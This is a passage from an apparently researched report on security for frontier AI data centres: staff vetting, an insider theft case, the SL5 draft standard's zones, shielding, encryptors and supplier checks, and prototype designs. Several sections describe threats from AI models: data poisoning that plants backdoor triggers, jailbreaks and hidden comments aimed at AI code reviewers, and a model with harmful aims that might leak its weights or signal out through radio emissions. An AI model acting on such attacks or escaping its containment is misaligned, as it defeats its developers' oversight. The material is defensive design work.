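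The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a higher level or whose behaviour raises an alarm. According to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide on a recruitment website, the government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years but has replaced these fixed reviews with continuous vetting. The SenL checks are more frequent than the old government reviews but draw on fewer records.

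Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting may not be good enough for SL5. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later working version of the rule, offers developers two paths. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to approve. This gives the strongest assurance but may need a new law. The other is SenL, which a developer can start without the government. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, lists personnel vetting among the ways agencies may assist AI companies, so a compromise between the two paths looks possible.

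Neither path yet settles how to vet foreign researchers. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* includes how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. Foreign police records may be hard to obtain or trust, and referees abroad may be under pressure from their governments.

### A technician's day and a researcher's day

Under the draft standard, SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone, the hardened area around protected systems, without an escort. Anyone else, including a SenL-4 employee, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the developer logs everything the visitor does. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The two working days described here follow these rules, but their timings and room layouts are illustrative.

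Suppose a technician from an accelerator manufacturer comes to repair a faulty rack. RAND's SL4 benchmark would exclude this person, while the draft SL5 standard admits vendors under escort. The technician leaves their phone, watch and tools in a locker, and two custodians provide a toolkit that never leaves the building. All three then go through a mantrap, a small lobby whose inner door opens only after the outer one has shut, and each must prove their identity separately.

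At the rack, one custodian watches the technician's hands while the other checks each step against the work order and records every part's serial number. If either custodian has to leave, work stops until a replacement arrives. All three go through the mantrap again after lunch. About six hours of technician work takes up the day for two of the company's most trusted employees. The custodians also need enough technical training to tell a spare part from a listening device, or they add little security.

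The researcher in this example works in a city office and holds SenL-4. Under the draft standard, every terminal on the isolated network must be inside a Red Zone, even if it is far from the data centre, so this researcher needs an escort to work at a desk. The draft does not limit how many people one escort may supervise, so a developer would presumably seat a group of researchers in one room with two custodians.

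In the morning the researcher writes an experiment and runs it in a confined part of the wider isolated network, where code does not need a full human review. In the afternoon the researcher wants to run a program directly on the weights. Nobody may write code interactively there, so the program must first be tested and signed, and the results may not arrive until the next day. If an operation on the weights needs two approvals, at least one must come from a SenL-5 custodian. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither part works alone. Before going home, the researcher reports a dinner with a foreign colleague and an upcoming holiday abroad.

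### How many custodians a site needs

The number of SenL-5 staff depends mostly on how many hours someone has to be on duty:

staff needed = people on duty at once × hours of cover a week ÷ hours each person is on duty a week

Suppose the site has about 1,000 accelerators and 100 researchers, who work in five supervised rooms. Each custodian on a 40-hour contract is on duty for about 32 hours a week, after allowing for holidays, illness and training.

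| Duty | Custodians at once | Hours a week | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall, day and night | 2 | 168 | 10.5 |
| Escorting repairs, 12 hours a day | 2 | 84 | 5.3 |
| Five research rooms, ten hours each weekday | 10 | 50 | 15.6 |

This comes to just over 31 people, or about 36 with a 15% reserve for vacancies and suspensions. Locking the hall behind alarms for 12 hours a night would reduce the total by about five, but any fault during those hours would have to wait until morning. Supervising researchers accounts for half of the total. The developer could avoid this by promoting the researchers to SenL-5, but 100 more people could then enter the data hall without an escort.

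At a larger site, repairs make up most of the custodians' work. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 37 confirmed or suspected hardware faults a day. If each fault needed a two-hour visit by two custodians, repairs alone would occupy about 32 full-time custodians. Some faults clear after a restart, so fewer custodians might be needed.

Every extra custodian is another person a foreign intelligence service could approach. The NIST catalogue suggests rotating duties to make it harder for a pair to collude in a theft. If supervisors picked the data hall's pair at random from all 36 custodians for each of 21 eight-hour shifts a week, two particular colleagues would be on duty together about once every 30 weeks. A state that had recruited both could wait for that shift, so rotation would only delay the theft. The two would still need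 further approval, which RAND's SL4 rule requires even for a pair.

### The Google prosecution

The best-documented insider theft from a leading AI company involved files on computing hardware and software, not model weights. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's TPU and GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. During this period, an early-stage Chinese company offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and Ding later founded a start-up in Shanghai.

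Google had guards, badge readers, two-factor logins and software that logged and flagged some data transfers. Ding avoided immediate detection by pasting text into the Notes app on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Google did not discover the uploads until 29 December 2023, about 19 months after the first and nearly eight months after the last of the series.

Google had already questioned Ding about new uploads made from China on 2 December, and Ding had signed a statement on 8 December promising that all copies were gone. On 29 December the company learned that Ding had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as the start-up's chief executive, and only then searched Ding's full network history. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a US office on three days when Ding was in China.

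A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft counts stood. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Ding was sentenced in September to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. A prison term this short may not deter someone who hopes to build a company on stolen designs, so developers can't rely on the courts to prevent theft.

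In the case of the former Google engineer found guilty of economic espionage and theft, an isolated network would probably have made the biggest difference, since a laptop on it could not have reached a personal cloud account. A limit on outbound data would have been almost useless because the stolen files could have been sent quickly even over a slow connection. The Department of Justice, in its announcement of the verdict, put the stolen material at more than 2,000 pages. At roughly three kilobytes a page, that is six megabytes of text, which would take eight minutes to send under a limit of 100 kilobits a second.

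Narrower access would also have helped. Ding mainly worked on software for GPUs, but the stolen files included detailed designs for Google's own TPU chips. Prosecutors argued that Ding copied more documents when investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. A reviewer who compared the files Ding opened with Ding's assigned work might have noticed the mismatch.

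The SenL rules would have had mixed results with Ding, who started in May 2019. An 18-month cycle would have included screenings in May 2022, the month the uploads began, and November 2023, six months after they ended. A 13-month cycle would have included one in August 2022, after the Chinese company had made its offer. That screening could have revealed the offer only if Ding had disclosed it or investigators had found it independently. Google's employment contract already banned conflicting outside work, and Ding never reported any. Self-reporting rules work best on honest employees, but they do give a company grounds to act once it finds an omission.

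The borrowed badge is easier to deal with, because a mantrap that also checked a fingerprint or iris would have stopped Ding's colleague from registering him as present.

### Ideas in people's heads

Under RAND's limits for weights, a developer can concentrate its strictest vetting on a few dozen people. Ideas are spread much more widely, through code, documents, chat messages and the memories of researchers and executives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal them, in nine categories. The experts they consulted rated routes that go through people as highly feasible for attackers at every grade, including amateurs. An attacker may not need to recruit an insider, because an employee can accidentally reveal an idea at a party or in a conference talk.

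RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add to the protection that a developer already needs for its weights:

- ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend good corporate security, including sharing information only with people who need it.
- ISL3 adds formal classification of research, an insider-threat programme and separation between parts of the network.
- ISL4 and ISL5 call for isolated and shielded workplaces, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

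Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels to conflict with productivity more than the equivalent levels for weights. Someone can guard a weights file without knowing how the model was trained, but researchers need to discuss their methods to improve them. Compartmentalisation makes it more likely that two teams will repeat the same failed experiment, or that nobody will see how two discoveries fit together.

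Departures are a further weakness. SenL-5 includes restrictions on staff after they leave, but California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A developer can sue a former employee who takes documents or reveals trade secrets, but that person will still remember which approaches failed, and this knowledge alone could save a rival months of work.

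### Privacy, discrimination and lost recruits

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside investigator for a personal report on someone. The employer must disclose the scope of the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the person request a copy. In Senate testimony cited by Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence. A copy of the report would show a spy what the investigators had noticed, but it also lets an honest applicant correct mistakes.

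Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the developer only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a small group of AI jobs. Either change would make vetting easier but give applicants less chance to challenge the result, so it would need an independent appeal to be fair.

Discrimination law also limits vetting. US employers generally may not reject people for their national origin or, in many cases, their citizenship status. Exceptions apply where a law or government contract requires citizens, but a developer that adopts SL5 voluntarily may not qualify for them. Just Security recommends assessing conduct instead, as a US arms export rule does with "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with government agents. This is fairer than a ban by nationality,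 but it will still affect people with family in China the most.

Even accurate vetting would reject far more honest people than foreign agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that one applicant in 1,000 is a foreign agent, and that vetting catches 80% of agents but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The developer would flag about 62 honest applicants for every agent it caught. That ratio may be acceptable for a few dozen custodians, because they could do great damage and the developer can recruit them from a wide pool of engineers and guards. It is much harder to justify for hundreds of researchers with rare skills.

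Just Security therefore recommends matching the checks to the access. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models would face questions about foreign ties, and only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through the most rigorous vetting. This would protect weights reasonably well while losing a modest number of recruits, but it would leave many lightly vetted people with knowledge of valuable methods. Applying the strictest checks to all of these people might drive some researchers out of American companies, and Just Security names China as the main alternative.

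## The draft standard for Security Level 5, March 2026

The Sensitivity Levels are part of a draft standard that also covers buildings, networks, machines and suppliers. The SL5 Task Force published it as version 0.1 in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues limited the draft to work that a developer has to begin years ahead, such as construction, hardware orders and building a security organisation. It omits many ordinary safeguards that SL5 also needs, so a site that met every rule in the draft would still fall short of SL5.

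### How the draft works and who contributed

The draft is an overlay, a set of additions and settings for an existing catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53. It covers 43 controls in ten families, a small fraction of the catalogue. For each control, the draft reprints NIST's text, fills in some of the blanks and usually adds guidance. One control, for example, requires an organisation to use a diverse set of technologies for components of its choice. The draft names network encryptors as the components and requires encryptors from at least two makers on each link.

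This format lets a security team that already uses the catalogue see what SL5 would add. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also recommends starting from a proven NIST baseline until a standard for AI data centres exists. However, Comer and Young (2026), in the slide deck *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, found that adding controls to general-purpose systems has "limited upside", and outlined a custom-built site with fixed software, no networking and few people on the premises. That is a good argument for a site that only runs finished models, but a research site has to change its software constantly. As a compromise, the draft applies the strictest software rules only to the innermost network.

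Thiergart and colleagues plan to base the complete version on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's grade for cloud services that handle Secret information. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned web page, describes a baseline version of SL5 with overlays that a developer can select.

A separate group of executives advised the Task Force's engineers and security specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology says this group included decision-makers from AI companies, national security leaders and chip providers. The draft's acknowledgements, which were unfinished in March, list former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud but nobody from Nvidia. Many developers would need Nvidia's cooperation to meet the chip requirements.

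*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives 4 June 2026 as the date of the latest update. That edition is still version 0.1, with the same open questions as in March. In the agenda for a July workshop, NIST (2026) listed a talk by Thiergart on the overlay, in the same session as RAND's SL3 standard. MATS mentions work on a new iteration and on "AI705", apparently an AI version of the SCIF rules. No version 0.2 appears to be public as of early December.

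### From the fence to the weights

The draft protects "covered models", which each developer designates for itself. It also protects research, the data that goes into the models, and the answers that come out of them. Unlike RAND's levels, it covers sabotage and disruption as well as theft.

The outermost layers are fences and building entrances, which give guards time to notice an intruder. These layers affect the choice of land, since a building on a busy street has little room for them. Parts of the building, such as a reception area or ordinary offices, can be Black Zones, with no network path to anything protected.

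The next zone, the Red Zone, follows ICD 705, the US rules for secure intelligence rooms. It has windows only where safety codes require them, and these must be shielded and impossible to open. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are forbidden, so researchers have to leave the zone to join a video call. All machines connect by cable, and staff remove or disable their wireless parts.

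The draft lets a developer that mainly wants to protect weights and encryption keys follow fewer of the ICD 705 rules than one that also fears sabotage, the loss of research ideas or a model acting against its developer. Thiergart and colleagues do not list which rules apply in each case, so an architect has to guess many of them.

The SL5 network, where most research takes place, is inside the Red Zones. It has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, but it can span several data centres and offices, including some in San Francisco. The draft calls this network air-gapped, although encrypted traffic between distant sites may travel through cables that outsiders can reach.

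The weight enclave is a smaller network inside the SL5 network. It contains the covered models and the machines that train, run, fine-tune or examine them. Less sensitive models stay outside. Code and requests enter the enclave through a controlled boundary, and answers leave through hardware that limits outbound data. The degree of separation is still undecided, and the enclave could be a rack, a room or a whole building. These options would differ greatly in cost.

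### Where AI researchers run their experiments

Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to do much of a developer's research, writing code for experiments and running it themselves. People could not review all this code without badly slowing the research. Running it unreviewed beside the weights would be dangerous, since one hidden instruction could copy the weights.

The draft therefore keeps the model inside the enclave and runs its experiments outside, on confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. In one arrangement the draft suggests, the covered model sends out only a high-level plan, and a less capable model in the wider network carries it out. A plan of 2,000 tokens is about 32,000 bits, so it could cross a boundary limited to 100 kilobits a second in about a third of a second.

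This also partly protects against a model with harmful aims, because the code it writes cannot run next to its own weights without passing the tests for enclave software. If the experimental code escaped its confinement, it could still reach research results on the wider network. An intruder there might learn how to build the next model without accessing the current one.

Some experiments, such as fine-tuning the covered model or studying its internal calculations, have to run on the model itself. The code for these must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters the enclave. The accelerators then check the signature on every program they run, as well as on their firmware, so an intruder who controls the host cannot simply start a new program. An approved program can still contain a mistake, and whoever holds the signing key can approve a malicious one.

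### Outside data in the staging area

An isolated network still needs web pages, software, books and test questions from outside. Any of these could carry an attack on the model. Poisoned training data can train the model to misbehave when it encounters a secret trigger, and text containing a jailbreak can make it ignore its rules. A comment hidden in software might lead an AI code reviewer to approve harmful code.

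Under the draft, all outside data first goes to a staging area on machines physically separate from the internal systems. There, automated detectors screen text, images, audio, video and code. Data that passes can move to the internal systems, while anything suspicious or ambiguous goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. Staff keep examples of the attacks they find and record which version of the detector screened each batch, so they can rescreen old data when the detectors improve.

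The draft's overview can be read as requiring people to review all outside data, but the detailed rule covers only quarantined data. Only the detailed rule is workable. A training set of 20 trillion tokens, for example, contains about 15 trillion words, which would take one person more than 100,000 years to read without a break. Even if the detectors flagged just 0.1% of it, reading that part would take one person about 500 working years, so the developer would have to rely on samples.

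Thiergart and colleagues admit that no available detector is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, even as the amount of clean data grew. If a detector caught 99% of such documents, an attacker could plant 25,000 and expect 250 to get past it. The backdoor they tested only made the model produce gibberish, and a more useful one might take more documents. Still, the staging area is better at stopping known attacks and keeping a record than at guaranteeing clean data. A developer also needs to test the trained model for strange behaviour and keep earlier checkpoints in case it discovers the poison later.

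### Shielded racks

The draft requires shielding around the Red Zone and again around each rack in the weight enclave that processes covered models. The second layer is required partly because an advanced model might be able to send messages to someone outside by deliberately varying its hardware's radio emissions.

The racks must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. At 10 gigahertz, waves are only three centimetres long and can leak through narrow gaps around doors and pipes. At 1 kilohertz, magnetic fields pass easily through thin metal, so the enclosure needs walls that are thick or made of a special magnetic material.

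A cluster of 100,000 accelerators in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks would need almost 1,400 of these enclosures, each with openings for coolant, power and data. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether to keep the full specification or reduce it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, existing data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals outside classified sites, so few commercial builders are likely to have experience providing it.

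Developers can add some protection to a finished building. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers a different situation, in which inspectors monitor a data centre whose owner may try to cheat. It concludes that tolerating a leak of a few kilobits a second makes the defences substantially cheaper. A leak that slow threatens short encryption keys but not weights, so a developer could accept cheaper shielding around the accelerators if it protected the machines that hold its keys much more strongly.

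### Two encryptors on every link

The draft requires at least two encryptors in a row, from different manufacturers, at each end of a link between sites. The second encrypts the output of the first, so a spy who knows a flaw in one maker's firmware still has to get through the other's encryption. The idea comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which calls it the "Rule of Two".

Each encryptor must also have a certificate at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption equipment. Level 3 is the second highest of four levels and includes protection against someone opening the case. Government agencies and their contractors can buy equipment that meets a higher NSA standard, called Type 1. Most AI companies would need the government's help to get Type 1 equipment, and the draft leaves open whether SL5 requires it.

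Adding devices also makes a link less reliable. The encryptors must fail closed, meaning that traffic stops when one breaks. If each works 99.9% of the time, a link with one at each end is down for about 17 hours a year, and a link with two at each end for about 35. A second line in parallel would reduce the downtime but need four more encryptors. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled on a design for such backups.

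### Inspecting parts and suppliers

A spy may find it easier to tamper with a part in a factory or warehouse than to break into a guarded building. The draft follows NIST's supply chain guidance and requires operators to inspect critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. They must also check for counterfeits and verify where components came from.

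The developer tests a sample of accelerators from each delivery before accepting it. The tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling is a good way to find a faulty design, since every chip would have the same fault, but it is unlikely to find a few altered chips. If a spy had tampered with five accelerators in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of including any of them.

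The draft also sets rules for the companies that supply parts. A developer keeps a list of suppliers, ranks them by how critical their products are and assesses them continuously. It writes its security requirements into their contracts, and suppliers must pass the relevant ones on to their own subcontractors. Outside engineers who develop hardware or software for the site also receive Sensitivity Levels.

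A large developer can probably impose these terms on a firm that makes racks or cables, but it has much less power over a chip factory that serves the whole electronics industry. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers where possible and finding other protections where there are too few. They mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which approves chip factories for sensitive work, though private companies can use it only when working for the government.

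### What an SL4 site can leave out

A developer building for SL4 does not need most of this yet. The table compares the draft with RAND's SL4 benchmark, and the last column is a judgement about what would be hard to add later.

| SL5 draft | At SL4 | Worth doing during construction |
|---|---|---|
| Red Zone built to SCIF rules | A guarded, dedicated room is enough | Solid walls from floor to ceiling, few openings, space for outer fences |
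| Shielded rooms and racks | Can leave out | A conductive layer in the walls, and floors with room and strength for heavier racks |
| Air-gapped research network | A few controlled connections are allowed | Spare cables and rooms for isolated terminals |
| Two encryptors on each link | Can leave out | Space and power for a second device |
| Staging area for outside data | Can leave out, since SL4 covers only theft | A separate room, and records of where data came from |
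| Accelerators that shut out the host | Confidential computing is required, but the host can take part | Security features in the contract for the next generation of chips |
| Rules for suppliers and subcontractors | Audited firmware and traceable software are required | Purchase records and inspection of parts on arrival |

Land and walls are the hardest things to change. A developer that chooses a cramped site, or one too small for a whole training run, cannot fix this with better equipment. Records are cheap to keep but almost impossible to recreate. If a server spent three weeks in an unknown warehouse, nobody can go back and observe what happened to it there.

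*Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post for companies' security chiefs, recommends taking the slow steps towards an air gap early if they don't disturb anyone's work. For example, a company could lay extra network cables and leave them unused. It could also record, with employees' consent, which websites they use, to learn what an isolated network would have to replace.

Buying the shielded racks would be premature for most SL4 sites, since the specification may change and the next accelerators may not fit. The bans on wireless devices and interactive coding can also wait, because they are mainly rules for staff. If the developer never moves to SL5, it will have wasted some money on the walls and floors, but far less than closing and rebuilding a working data hall would cost.

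### Problems the draft leaves unsolved

**Private certification.** A government official who inspects a SCIF does not work for the builder and can refuse to approve it. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager approves the site. This person may be under pressure from a chief executive who has spent billions of dollars on the site and wants to open it before a competitor opens its own. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An outside inspector who could publish a refusal would help, even without a government's authority. Until there is one, customers and governments should treat a company's claim to meet SL5 as the company's own opinion.

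**Links between sites.** The draft bans direct links between weight enclaves but lets research traffic travel between sites, although Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that encryption can protect this traffic from a leading state. If the encryption failed, the limit on outbound data would still slow the theft of weights, but the state could read the company's code and results. A developer that took this risk seriously would have to move its researchers to the data centre, and many of them would probably resist.

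When Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft, no accelerator on sale met all its requirements. The draft tells developers to put the missing features into purchase contracts before tapeout, when a finished chip design goes to the factory. If the right chips aren't ready by 2028 or 2029, a developer could open a strong site, with shields, guards and signed code, that still doesn't meet the draft because its chips can't withstand a compromised host.

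### Encryptors after the December 2026 announcement

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in one company's product. The companies did not name the algorithms or describe the methods, and they said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public.

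An encryptor normally uses public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key with the device at the other end, then uses a faster cipher to encrypt the data with that key. The weaknesses probably concern the public-key step, since both companies recommend replacing the affected methods with NIST's post-quantum standards, which are mainly for public-key cryptography. These standards use different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers.

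This exposes a gap in the draft's two-encryptor rule. Different manufacturers are unlikely to make the same programming mistake, but they often use the same standard algorithms, so a flaw in the mathematics could defeat both devices. The draft's rules for encryptors require a certificate and two suppliers, but not post-quantum algorithms.

Three days before the joint statement, the NSA had urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that new equipment for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The NSA also told operators to list the public-key algorithms they use and to deal with equipment that can't receive updates. A private AI data centre is not normally subject to the 2027 requirement, but its owner would be unwise to buy an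 encryptor that doesn't meet it. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their switch by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Changing to the new standards does not guarantee long-term security. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two post-quantum standards at the centre of the US government's plans. According to Otto, the company reported no practical break but was "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long term. The joint statement describes the two sets of findings as unrelated.

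A buyer in December 2026 therefore needs an encryptor whose algorithms the owner can replace. The purchase contract should cover the update and any new certificate it requires, because a device that loses its certificate no longer meets the draft standard. The developer could also have the two encryptors on each link use algorithms based on different mathematics, so that a spy would have to break both.

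A developer could also avoid the public-key step by having couriers carry fresh random keys between its sites. Four sites have at most six direct links between them. Encryption would then rely only on the faster cipher, which is usually AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on AES, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use. Courier keys would be impractical for a public website with millions of visitors, but they suit a small private network that already has vetted custodians.

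A spy can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a method becomes available. Weights lose value quickly, and the draft keeps large transfers of them off these links. Staff records and the designs of security systems stay sensitive for much longer, so the links that carry them should change first.

Accelerators may be harder to fix than encryptors. Under the draft, each chip checks its firmware with keys that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. If those keys belong to an affected algorithm, someone who learned the method might be able to forge the manufacturer's signature, and replacing the keys could mean replacing the chip. The forger would still have to get the firmware onto the machine, perhaps before it reached the site. Since the public does not know which algorithms are affected, a developer ordering accelerators now should ask the manufacturer which signature algorithm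 each chip uses and whether anyone can change it after delivery.

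## Prototype facilities and designs, 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a finished AI data centre built to SL4 or SL5. Governments and companies already run AI systems with some of the same protections. Two groups are working on test facilities, and RAND has published a design for a site that would only run trained models.

### Systems already in use

Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, has a small AI test system called Kingfisher. Sandia says it has installed the first four of eight planned computers from Cerebras, whose processors are single chips about as wide as a dinner plate. A government programme on AI for nuclear deterrence funds the system. Justin Newcomer, a senior manager, said it would help the laboratories develop large models on secure internal data from all three sites, without many of the memory and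 power problems of GPUs.

Kingfisher is relevant to weight security because a model trained on nuclear weapons data needs strong protection itself, although Sandia does not present it as a test of that. It is weak evidence of how strict rules would affect an AI company, because people who join a weapons laboratory expect to work under them. Engineers are comparing the two settings, and for a July workshop NIST listed a talk on security in supercomputing and AI, "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?", by Lowell Wofford of Amazon's cloud business.

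Google has offered its Gemini models on an air-gapped version of its cloud since August 2025, and named Singaporean government agencies among the early customers. It announced contracts for isolated clouds with Britain's Ministry of Defence that September and with NATO's communications agency in November. The isolation mainly protects the customer's data. It may make the model weights harder to protect, because Google has to place copies in buildings where other organisations' technicians can reach the servers. Protecting the weights then depends heavily on the hardware, where the physical attacks of 2025 were most damaging.

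Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which launched in 2024, is closer to a special-purpose machine. Apple runs AI models on servers with its own processors and leaves out the remote login and debugging tools that administrators normally use. It publishes the software for outsiders to inspect, and a user's phone will not send a request to a server running any other software. Apple built the system to keep users' requests private, even from its own staff. The design suggests that a company can operate a large AI service without giving administrators free access, but the service takes requests from the public internet, so it is far more exposed than an SL5 site should be.

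Smaller companies sell some of the parts of a secure data centre. *Prem launches Enclave for secure sovereign AI clusters* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that extends confidential computing and post-quantum encryption from one machine to a whole cluster. Prem aims it at organisations that run open-weight models on sensitive data, so the data is usually what needs to be kept secret. A buyer who wanted to protect secret weights would still have to provide the guarded building.

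### The SL5 Task Force's mock data centres

The SL5 Task Force is attempting to build a harder kind of site, one that would protect a developer's core internal work, including research. According to MATS, the group planned to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier developers "this year", in addition to its mock data centres. MATS's description is undated, but "this year" probably meant 2026 because the description mentions a 2026 fellowship held by Thiergart. The Task Force does not appear to have named the partner companies, published a size or budget, or announced that the prototype is finished.

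The Institute for Security and Technology, where the group started, had listed prototypes of security measures for a cluster among the expected results. A complete data centre is more ambitious because the measures have to work together. Fellows on the MATS programme can work on secure purchasing, checking hardware and software, and designing simple custom hardware where necessary, so the group apparently does not expect to be able to buy everything it needs.

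A mock site is well suited to testing physical components because many of the tests need no accelerators. For example, engineers could fill a shielded rack with electric heaters that produce the same 120 kilowatts as Nvidia's 72-accelerator design, and check whether the coolant pipes carry the heat away and whether signals escape through the pipe openings. At an illustrative $40,000 each, 72 real accelerators would cost about $2.9 million, and a mistake with the coolant could ruin them.

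To test the shielding, an engineer puts a transmitter inside the rack and checks whether the signal outside is 100 decibels weaker, as the draft standard requires. The engineer repeats the measurement at many frequencies, and again after technicians have opened and closed the door a few hundred times, since worn seals can leak. Engineers can't learn from a mock site how real accelerators behave when they fail, or what signals they give off while running a model.

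The results of the Task Force's planned productivity measurements will depend heavily on which tools researchers have behind the air gap. Losing access to the web and an AI coding assistant will probably slow them down a lot, but having a strong model inside the isolated network may prevent nearly all of that slowdown. A frontier developer can install its own best model there, so a test that gave the isolated group no AI tools would overstate the loss of productivity. The researchers should also have time to get used to the network before measurement starts.

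### Intelligence Security Laboratories and fail-safe design

According to F4 Fund, Intelligence Security Laboratories uses a "fail-safe cyber physical approach". The group compares its engineering to that of aircraft and reactors. It does not appear to have published a design, size, cost or test result.

A fail-safe system is designed to end up in a safe state when parts break. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the magnets release the rods, which drop and stop the reaction without anyone having to act. In a secure cluster, a relay could similarly keep the outbound connection open only while it received a steady signal from the monitoring system. If an intruder switched off the monitoring, the connection would close.

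The designer has to decide what "safe" means for each part. Locksmiths call a door fail-safe if it unlocks during a power cut so that people can escape, and fail-secure if it stays locked. A data hall needs both, because staff must be able to leave during a fire and a thief must not be able to enter by cutting the power.

False alarms are the main practical problem. If a cluster has 100 sensors, each sensor gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days, and any one of them can stop the cluster, it will stop about every ten days. Reactor designers reduce these stoppages by installing sensors in groups of three and requiring two to agree before the system acts. An attacker would then have to disable two of the three to hide an intrusion.

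The comparison with aircraft and reactors is imperfect because their safety calculations deal largely with accidental failures. Three sensors of the same model rarely break by chance in the same hour, but a spy who knows a flaw in that model can disable all three at once. A saboteur could also trigger the shutdown repeatedly. A fail-safe cluster therefore needs different kinds of sensors and an owner who can tolerate interruptions.

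### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, is the most developed public design for a site that only runs trained models. Its partitions, data diodes and verified message rules are meant to protect the algorithms and the data users send in, as well as the weights.

A common kind of data diode is a modified fibre-optic link with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other. Because the detector cannot send light, no change in software can make data flow the other way. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it does so in software. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) points out that an attacker could exploit a flaw in that software and change the firewall's rules.

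The missing return path makes lost data harder to recover. Ordinary network software waits for the receiver to confirm each packet and resends any that are lost. The receiver cannot send confirmations back through a diode, so the sender has to repeat packets or add spare data from which the receiver can rebuild the missing parts. Suppose the link loses one packet in 1,000 at random and the sender transmits everything three times. The link would then lose all three copies of about one packet in a billion. A two-terabyte model fills about 1.3 billion packets of 1,500 bytes, so loading it through the diode would still leave about one gap, and the sender would need a better repair method.

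A diode protects secrecy when it points inwards, because nothing can leave through it, and protects the system behind it from tampering when it points outwards, because nothing can enter. A site that receives questions and returns answers needs traffic both ways, so two diodes alone give it neither guarantee. It also needs the verified rules, which decide what may cross.

### One request through the partitions

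RAND's partitions may differ from this simplified layout, which illustrates how such parts could handle a single question:

1. A user types a question at an approved terminal. An intake machine outside the protected area converts the text into a message of fixed length, made up of token numbers, and sends it through an inward diode.
2. A small checking circuit rejects the message if it has the wrong length or contains a number outside the model's vocabulary. The circuit cannot run programs, so an attacker has very little to take over.
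3. The question enters the partition that holds the weights. The hosts and accelerators there calculate the answer, which is another list of token numbers.
4. A release circuit checks the answer's format, deducts its size from the daily outbound allowance, records a copy and sends it through an outward diode.
5. A machine outside turns the numbers back into text and displays the answer.

A hacker who took over the intake machine could read and alter the questions but could not reach the weights. If the hacker also took over the hosts, they could send stolen data out only as answers, within the allowance.

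The limit would hardly affect ordinary use. At 100 kilobits a second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take five years, but a 500-token answer takes less than a tenth of a second to send. The connection could carry about a million such answers a day.

### What a formal proof covers

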